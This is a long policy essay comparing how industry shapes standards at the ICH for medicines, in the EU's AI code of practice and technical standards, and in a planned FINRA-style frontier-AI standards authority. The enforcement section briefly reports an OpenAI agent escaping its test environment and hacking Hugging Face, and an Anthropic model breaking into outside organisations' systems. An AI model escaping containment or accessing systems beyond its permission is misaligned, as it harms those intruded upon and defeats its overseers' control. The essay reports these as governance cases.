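Drug companies sell the same medicine in many countries, and each country's regulator decides whether to approve it. Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up the ICH in 1990 to align the technical evidence that regulators ask for. Under the ICH's older structure, three of the six official parties were industry associations, and each party could name experts to every working group, according to VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH* (2017).

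The ICH became an association under Swiss law in 2015, with an assembly of all its members, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*. Regulators from more countries have since joined. RAPS's *ICH announces new topics* reports that Nigeria and South Africa were among the latest, and that the ICH had 25 members and 41 observers ahead of its June 2026 meeting.

A guideline goes through five steps, and industry's role shrinks along the way.

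| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A working group writes a technical document | Experts from regulators and industry |
| 2a | The assembly accepts that there is enough scientific consensus | All members, including industry associations |
| 2b | The technical document becomes a draft guideline | Regulators only |
| 3 | Regulators consult the public in their own regions, and the experts revise the draft | Regulators' experts sign the result |
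| 4 | The ICH adopts the guideline | Regulators only |
| 5 | Each regulator puts it into effect under its own procedures | Regulators |

Akarinohon's encyclopedia article *International Conference on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* describes the split at the second step. The split matters because industry associations belong to the assembly that must reach consensus at step 2a. If the assembly reads "consensus" strictly, industry can hold up a document before regulators can endorse it. Regulators have clearer control at step 4, where only regulators' experts sign the final draft and only regulators adopt it, according to LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*.

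The ICH (2021) says in its thirtieth-anniversary history that its structure gives regulators the final say. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the guidelines as the product of regulators and industry associations and "approved by each". The FDA's description is fair for the early steps but misleading about adoption.

The M14 guideline sets out how to plan, analyse and report studies that use health records or insurance claims to check the safety of medicines already on sale. These studies can find side effects that the original trials were too small to detect, but they can easily go wrong, for instance if doctors gave the new drug mostly to sicker patients. The regulators adopted M14 on 4 September 2025, and European Pharmaceutical Review notes that it allows for regional differences in how regulators define the data. A company that disliked its requirements could argue against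 them in the working group through its association, or in the public consultation, but it could not vote the guideline down.

Regulators that belong to the ICH must implement its guidelines, according to ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines*, an article from a pharmaceutical engineering society, and some regulators outside the ICH also draw on them. This duty is weaker evidence of adoption than a record of which regulators have implemented the guidelines and how faithfully. Companies also have a reason to follow the guidelines because they need a regulator's approval to sell a medicine. In the United States the guidelines are formally only guidance, so a company may propose another method, but it must persuade the FDA that its evidence is just as good.

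### The argument over cancer tests

Critics have charged that industry shapes the ICH's standards, even though officials control their adoption. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed studied the ICH's work on animal testing in the 1990s. In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), they argued that regulators and large companies had used talk of innovation and scientific progress to justify looser safety tests.

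One of Abraham and Reed's examples was cancer testing. Companies had usually given a new drug to both rats and mice for about two years, most of the animals' lives, and looked for tumours. A 1997 ICH guideline let them run one long study, normally in rats, and replace the other with a shorter test, such as one in mice genetically altered to develop tumours quickly. This saves companies time and money, but Abraham and Reed doubted that the ICH had the scientific evidence to claim that such changes kept patients equally safe.

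The ICH's defenders reply that the second long study seldom changed a regulator's decision, partly because mice develop many tumours that have no bearing on people. They also say that harmonisation removed wasteful repetition. Before it, a company might repeat an animal study or a clinical trial because two regulators wanted slightly different versions. Such repetition adds little knowledge, and it delays useful medicines, uses more animals and exposes more volunteers to risk.

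Both arguments apply to the rule on long-term toxicity tests in dogs and other non-rodents. American regulators had generally wanted twelve months of dosing, while Europe accepted six. The ICH settled on nine in 1998. Companies could then use one study for both markets instead of duplicating tests, but the American requirement also fell by a quarter. Whether patients lost anything depends on how many harmful effects appear only between the ninth and twelfth months, a scientific question that can't be answered by pointing to the savings or the industry's presence.

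It is also hard to say how much of this the industry caused. Regulators had to agree to each change, and they had their own reasons to want faster reviews and fewer animal tests. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, Abraham and Reed's case is suggestive but incomplete. It does show that the working group is the place to look for influence. A regulator at step 4 sees a finished text that its own experts have already signed, and it would need a strong reason to reopen a question such as the choice between nine and twelve months.

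### What officials gain by keeping the decision

Firms seem willing to negotiate without a deciding vote. The pharmaceutical industry has stayed in the ICH even though regulators alone adopt its guidelines. In the EPA interviews, nobody who discussed the decision to join a negotiation mentioned the agency's refusal to commit to the result in advance. Some were attracted by the rare chance to influence policy. This weakens the argument that frontier developers would not take part in an AI standards body unless they could vote on its rules, though they might have more alternatives than a company that the EPA regulates.

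It is less certain that firms comply as well without a vote, because the studies of negotiated rulemaking measured lawsuits and opinions, not whether factories obeyed the rules. The drug guidelines suggest that a vote matters less than what a firm loses by ignoring the standard. A company that skips a required cancer study risks a refusal from the regulator and years of lost sales. An AI developer would have a similar reason to comply if officials could keep an untested model off the market. If officials could only publish a critical report, they might need developers' goodwill much more, and a vote could be one way to get it.

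Giving officials the final decision prevents a deadlock only if they can finish the rule themselves. The EPA has its own scientists and legal powers, so it could complete the farmworker rule after the talks broke down. An AI body whose staff could not design a dangerous-capability test without the developers would be in a much weaker position, even if its charter gave officials the final decision. The body would need its own testers, access to the models and a deadline after which it could adopt a rule without consensus.

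An AI standards body would also need safeguards at the drafting stage. None of the ICH's six founding parties represented patients, and the public could comment only after the experts had produced a draft. An AI body could include independent researchers and civil society groups in its working groups from the start, and publish each draft with the reasons for every change. If developers persuaded a group to cut a testing period from eight weeks to four, the officials voting on the standard would then know who had asked for the cut and what evidence supported it.

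## The EU code of practice and technical standards for AI

The European Union produced its code of practice for general-purpose AI much as regulators produce the drug guidelines. Companies argued over the text, and officials decided whether to accept it. No developer had a vote, yet several changes between drafts matched what developers wanted. Companies can also influence AI rules through the national committees that vote on technical standards. The case for a formal vote therefore depends on how a vote compares with the influence developers already have.

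### How the code came about

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that this duty applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The code of practice fills in what the Act leaves vague, such as what an adequate risk assessment involves. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

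Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Those that don't must prove compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the drafts they published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged the code adequate.

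### Separate meetings for developers

Developers met the chairs of the drafting groups in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and small businesses, could not attend. Sources told the investigators that these organisations never received the workshop minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

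In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials telling them that only minor changes were still possible.

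Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, near the end of the drafting, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, so not all the criticism came from campaigners.

The Commission did not answer the two groups' questions before the groups published, and in its own account it stresses the experts' independence and the number of participants. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but most of them could not question the chairs directly.

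Separate workshops are defensible. A company can hardly describe its server security to hundreds of strangers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain also told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Neither reason explains why the other participants got no minutes, or why only some companies saw the late text.

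Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process, and took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem.

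### What changed between the first and final drafts

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Cyberattack; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattack; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
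| Outside evaluation | Independent expert assessment, in general terms | Outside evaluators required, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | First report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm |

The best-documented change concerns discrimination. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* shows that the first draft listed it as a systemic risk. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks that they could choose to consider. In confidential papers to member states, Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional group, and the third draft moved it there. The final code requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look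 for further risks, but it no longer requires them all to assess discrimination.

A written demand followed by a matching change is good evidence that companies influenced the content. It isn't conclusive, because the chairs may have agreed with the companies' legal argument. The Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable models, and small, cheap models can discriminate too.

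Automated AI research also stopped being a separate item on the list. The campaigners do not report that any company asked for this change, so it would be wrong to count it as a lobbying success.

A non-profit representative told the investigators that companies had pushed back on outside evaluation, though much less than on copyright. The exceptions in the final code could matter a great deal. The developer is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as an older one, and its search for evaluators may fail because it offers them too little time or access. No published demand matches these exceptions as closely as the demand on discrimination matches the final code.

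The rule on reporting incidents became stricter. The final code gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. These deadlines are harder to dispute than a standard such as "undue delay". So developers did not win every point in the safety chapter. They did better on copyright. An early draft would have required them to check that outside datasets respected copyright, while the third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about those datasets.

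### Refusing to sign

Although developers could not vote the code down, they could refuse to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. A civil society representative told the investigators that a code without the big companies' signatures would be "a joke", and that the drafters therefore wanted to make enough concessions to get those signatures.

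Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission gave companies this leverage by treating signatures as the measure of success. The Commission could have given the code general validity without any signatures, which would have made it the official yardstick for every developer. The Act would have bound the companies whether or not they signed. As with the negotiated environmental rules in the United States, refusing gives a company power only to the extent that officials are reluctant to go ahead without it.

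The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

Signing also gives companies a continuing role. The signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the code consistently. Its discussions, for example about what counts as a qualified outside evaluator, could matter a great deal. Companies that signed take part in them, but civil society groups are not members by right.

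### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes supervision in that first year as very cooperative. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

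The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

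In October the German news agency dpa reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both developers had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

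Both companies had signed the code, so signing it did not prevent serious incidents. It is also unclear whether the code's reporting rule worked well. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to a headline that Euractiv links to, but whether it met the deadline depends on the order of events.

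A gap in the law may also limit the investigation. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If they are right, the Commission could not fine a developer for an agent that escaped during a test, whatever the developer had promised by signing the code.

The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) and appears not to have fined either by early December. Cases may take years. Under a draft procedure, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Capacity is another constraint, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement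 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

So far there is little evidence on whether companies that helped to shape the code comply better than those that refused to sign it. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's published account of how it follows the code, but a company's account of its own compliance is weak evidence. A useful test would compare Meta with the signatories on things outsiders can check, such as whether independent evaluators examined a model before release and how long they had.

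### How technical standards get made

The AI Act also relies on technical standards, mainly for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The subjects covered include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, so similar standards could one day apply to frontier models.

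The members of CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, cast the votes. The worldwide organisations, ISO and IEC, give each country one vote. Their joint AI committee has 45 participating countries. A standard needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If only those 45 countries vote, 12 can block a standard.

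Companies take part in this system by joining the national bodies. A multinational can pay for membership in every country where it has a branch and then ask to join each national delegation. Its staff can therefore help decide how several countries vote. In the working groups that write the text, these employees represent themselves and their employers, not a country.

Outsiders cannot easily see who takes part, because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants and their code of conduct forbids people at meetings to reveal who else was there. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to work on the European AI committee, JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

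The figure is rough because companies alone made up only 38 per cent, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so some may have worked for governments or charities. The sample also missed many members. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the missing people were. But the Commission, which has the full list, acknowledges that industry holds the majority.

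National committees have a similar makeup. Experts representing corporate interests made up 56 per cent of the French committee, 50 per cent of the British and 58 per cent of the Dutch, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations.

An expert with long experience of AI standards described seeing people from seven countries support the same point, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". The expert was anonymous, so the story is hard to check. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for Europe's consumer organisations, described a milder case, in which one country's expert defended a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company.

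"Big Tech" and frontier AI developers are not quite the same group. More than half of the company representatives that the researchers found worked for European firms, in fields such as medical devices and telecoms. Microsoft and IBM had the most representatives of any American companies, with four each.

### Who can afford to take part

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write or use them and people from competing organisations. They asked mainly about standards for fairness in language models, but much of what they heard concerns the standards process in general.

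Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries struggled to take part because of the time and money it required. One interviewee contrasted well-paid people who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Each country has one vote, which gives countries from the Global South the same formal power as the United States, but they often abstained because they had followed the discussions less closely.

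Claes-Mikael Ståhl of the European Trade Union Confederation writes in Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* (2024) that trade unions are also often outvoted in standards bodies and have far fewer resources than companies. He would rather settle workplace questions at the International Labour Organization (ILO), where unions have votes of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed more EU funding for civil society groups that join the European committee, and a central hub to support them.

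Wider participation can slow standard-setting. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers who could not attend meetings regularly would reopen questions the others had nearly settled. An ISO standard already takes 18 to 36 months. The European committee missed its original target of April 2025, and the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

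OpenAI and several other advanced AI developers were largely absent from ISO and IEC, according to the interviews. They had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn the procedures, and they preferred faster bodies closer to the industry. Three of them now plan their own standards authority. Nobody in the study seems to have blamed their absence on the lack of a vote, so offering them one might not have persuaded them to take part.

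The Commission defends the industry majority as a "functional feature" of highly technical work. A European standard also gains its legal effect only if the Commission accepts it, and member states and the European Parliament can object. This check has some force, since the Commission considered ISO and IEC's standard for managing AI unsuitable for the Act, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. But officials who reject a late standard must wait for another, which makes it tempting to accept one that is merely adequate.

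### Whether an open vote would be easier to police

A vote in a company's own name would be easier to see than influence through national delegations. Outsiders cannot currently tell how far Microsoft's staff affected the German, British or Irish vote. If Microsoft voted in its own name, a limit like ICANN's on council seats per company could keep it to one vote.

But giving Microsoft a vote would not remove its staff from those delegations or stop a consultant from speaking for an undisclosed client. To limit this indirect influence, the standards body would need a public register of every participant's employer and paying clients, whether or not companies had votes. It could then, for instance, count everyone a company pays as one participant in a working group and bar the company from heading more than one delegation.

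A recorded vote on the EU code in July 2025 would also have revealed little. It would probably have shown Meta against the text and most other developers in favour, which the signatures already show. It would not have shown who wanted discrimination moved to the optional list. Campaigners learned that from confidential papers, and the Commission could have made it public by publishing every written comment and the minutes of every workshop.

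Votes can also be secret, as they were when registries and registrars approved ICANN's abuse rules. Voting rights are harder to withdraw than access to private workshops, because the Commission can end the workshops whenever it likes, while a company with a vote may be able to use it to oppose removing its voting rights.

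## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write safety standards for frontier AI through their own organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have opened by early December. EU officials had to judge the code of practice adequate before companies could rely on it, but no official would judge the new organisation's standards in this way. The founders have published no voting rules, so it is unclear whether the companies would approve the standards themselves or leave that to an independent board.

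### What is known about the plan

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has confirmed only this outline. Most other details come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relies on "people familiar with the matter". *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report in English, and *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) does so at greater length in Chinese.

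According to these unnamed sources, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group was still discussing whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models, but part of the group thought CAISI might lack the resources for increasingly complex tests. If the authority only certified auditors, it would have to rely on them to report paying clients that gave them too little time or access, which its own testers would notice directly.

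The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but its founders have not decided who can join. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably stay outside the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The founders have not set out any enforcement powers, so a developer that failed a test might be expelled or might only receive a private letter.

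The working group had also discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet approached everyone on its list. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He may be well qualified, but the authority would have to decide whether someone tied to one of its members counts as independent.

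The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint from June 2026, argued the world needed more than voluntary commitments. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Washington was considering such a body. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 reports public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

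If that account is right, the founders did not design the authority to avoid supervision. They would still benefit from the lack of it, and might be less keen on federal oversight once their own rules were in place.

### The brokerage regulator they took as a model

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and most brokers must belong to it to do business. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with an industry member, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one.

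If all 22 governors vote and a tie counts as defeat, a rule needs 12 votes. The public governors can adopt a rule that every industry governor opposes, but only if they all agree. The independence of each public governor matters a great deal, because the industry governors need only one public ally to block a rule and two to adopt one.

Brokers have a formal vote through their governors on FINRA's board, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, can overrule the board. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, and it can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them, though it rarely does so. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

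There is less evidence on how well this model works than on how it is organised. Thomas points out that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. This shows that Congress finds the model convenient, but not that it reduces fraud or blackouts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC went from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". It considers some of this growth in federal control justified, which suggests that brokers needed closer supervision than the original arrangement gave them.

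Other assessments come from people with firm views on regulation. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports an AI version of FINRA because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking, though it recalls that an article in the same publication a year earlier called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable. From the other side of politics, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Both the criticism and the praise are mainly about accountability and speed. Data on whether brokers break the rules again after FINRA disciplines them would be better evidence on compliance.

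FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so no single broker can expect to control its industry seats. The AI authority would start with three members, and each founder could take a seat. If the charter required the founders to agree, each would have a veto.

### What the plan lacks without a supervisor

Thomas proposed a federally supervised body for frontier AI, and his design helps show what the private version would be missing.

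| Problem | What the supervisor could do in Thomas's design | Without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The body proposes a weak testing rule | Send it back, or impose its own rule if the body misses a deadline or responds inadequately | The members can keep the weak rule |
| The membership threshold favours the founders | Set the threshold itself | The authority sets it |
| A board candidate is too close to the industry | Veto the candidate | The authority's own appointment rules decide |
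| The body ignores a violation | Act against the developer, or penalise the body | Members, staff or the press must raise it |
| A developer disputes a finding | Hear an appeal, which can then go to a federal court | The charter would have to create an appeal |

The power to impose a rule is probably the most important of these. Thomas argues that a self-regulator without outside pressure does best for its members by writing one set of rules that meets its obligations and then stopping. Firms draft further rules when they expect the government to write harsher ones otherwise. American environmental negotiations relied on the same threat. Existing laws would put some pressure on the AI authority, because its founders must still comply with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. But neither law gives officials the power to rewrite the authority's standards.

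The lack of a federal supervisor could matter more if audit reports are confidential. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a federally overseen body to which auditors would confidentially submit their final reports. Companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished. There are good reasons for confidentiality, since a report on a weakness in a model's safeguards could help criminals exploit it. A federal supervisor could at least examine the body and ask what had happened to an unfavorable report. If the private authority adopted the same confidentiality without a supervisor, outsiders might never learn that such a report existed.

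The AI authority's penalties would also be weaker than FINRA's. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion can end the firm's business. A developer expelled from the AI authority could keep its models on the market unless customers, insurers or governments required membership. One advantage of this weakness is that companies would find it harder to use the authority to exclude a rival.

Thomas notes that the president can now fire the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal supervisor would be under political control. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and officials who answer to him might soften a testing rule or use it against a developer he disliked. Thomas would therefore rely for independence on the board, whose members the president could not remove.

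But his method of choosing that board gives the industry considerable power over its independent members. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. On a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry governors could reject any candidate. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule might also keep out the people most willing to vote against the industry. Developers could be allowed to object publicly to a candidate but not to block the appointment.

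### Speed and expertise

The founders have good reasons to want a specialised body. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes changing the tests perhaps every quarter and dropping old ones once models have mastered them. ISO's procedures are far too slow for that. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a model in the United States only if it had passed them.

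Google argues that a body outside the civil service could pay experts market salaries. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, more than Congress normally lets civil servants earn. A specialised body could also replace improvised government action. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that a federal export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June, and that the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without an established procedure. With a standard agreed in advance, both sides would have known what evidence the company needed to produce.

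Thomas's design would use the industry's knowledge mainly in drafting, with technical staff writing the rules with help from engineers on loan from developers. The board would approve the rules and settle disputes. Thomas thinks its members need judgement and skill in oversight more than scientific distinction.

Developers' votes may even make testing less effective. Hassabis wants the body eventually to create tests that developers have not seen and so cannot train a model to pass. A developer's representative who voted on those tests would normally need to know what was in them. The body could ask members to approve only the general method and leave the questions to its staff, but then the vote would add little expertise.

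Industry funding creates a similar problem, because a developer could threaten to withhold money from a body that failed its model. Thomas would instead raise the money from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. A private authority could not impose such a levy, but it could ask members to commit several years of funding in advance, which would make a threat to withdraw it less immediate.

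### Whether rivals could use it as a cartel

American antitrust law treats an agreement to set safety standards differently from an agreement to slow development. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, explains that courts have not generally supported bare agreements among competitors to restrain innovation, but usually accept genuine standard-setting. Someone challenging a standard must show that the participants have market power and that the standard limits competition on price or quality. In one case, a court upheld a private body's standards for commercial refrigerators because a rejected manufacturer could not show that the body had discriminated against it or acted in a plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable way.

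A shared test for cyberattack capabilities would therefore probably survive a legal challenge if it applied equally to everyone. A joint decision to delay new models would be legally riskier. Hassabis suggested that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough, but a private authority would face more legal risk in doing so than one acting under a federal statute.

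The courts have also dealt with companies that misused votes on a safety standard. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, organised votes inside the National Fire Protection Association against a plastic alternative. Hovenkamp reports that they told their members to vote against it whatever its merits. The association later reversed its position under the threat of antitrust action, and builders now widely use plastic conduit. The case shows that companies can use votes to turn a safety standard against a competitor, and that ordinary antitrust law can undo the damage.

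A broad exemption for AI developers could remove that remedy. The bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 seems more limited. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that it would exempt the sharing of threat information among AI labs. This would let one developer warn another about an attack without protecting a vote to exclude a competitor. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) nevertheless calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Thomas favours an exception for safety coordination under a statute, which would at least provide government supervision.

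Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the founders, but his question about who gets to take part is fair because the founders have not published an answer.

Compliance costs may be a smaller obstacle than critics fear. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) points out that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle complex certification, while startups and open-model developers would find it much harder. But Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Thomas argues that taking part costs little compared with training a frontier model. A startup with enough money to train such a model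 could therefore probably pay for the tests.

A rule's content could do more harm than the cost of complying with it. Suppose the authority required developers to be able to withdraw any model after release. Google could shut off access to a model on its own servers, but a developer that had published its model could not recall the copies. The rule might be justified, because a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw is a real problem, but it would also remove a group of competitors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had voted for it while open-model developers had no vote, outsiders would have trouble telling whether safety or reducing competition had been the stronger motive. Publishing the technical case for the rule would help, as would giving open-model developers seats from the start.

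Developers can also gain influence by controlling which subjects the body covers. Google's proposal would focus its regulator on national-security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave harms from everyday AI products largely to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that a regulated company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The division is sensible up to a point, since testing for biological weapons needs different experts from protecting children who use chatbots. But registries and registrars at ICANN also protected themselves by limiting what their contract talks could cover before anyone voted.

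### What developers have asked for

In the summer of 2026, before the private plan took shape, the chief executives of the three companies each compared the regulation they wanted with an existing organisation, according to Axios.

| Chief executive | Comparison | What the body would do |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a model's release from the start |
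| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight would begin with voluntary reviews, which could become mandatory |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to models and markets to secure compliance |

Of the three bodies, only FINRA gives companies seats with votes. Officials make the binding decisions at the Federal Aviation Administration, and governments run the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman's comparison to the atomic energy agency therefore does not imply that OpenAI would vote on international rules, and under Amodei's comparison to the aviation agency, Anthropic would have to comply with officials' decisions.

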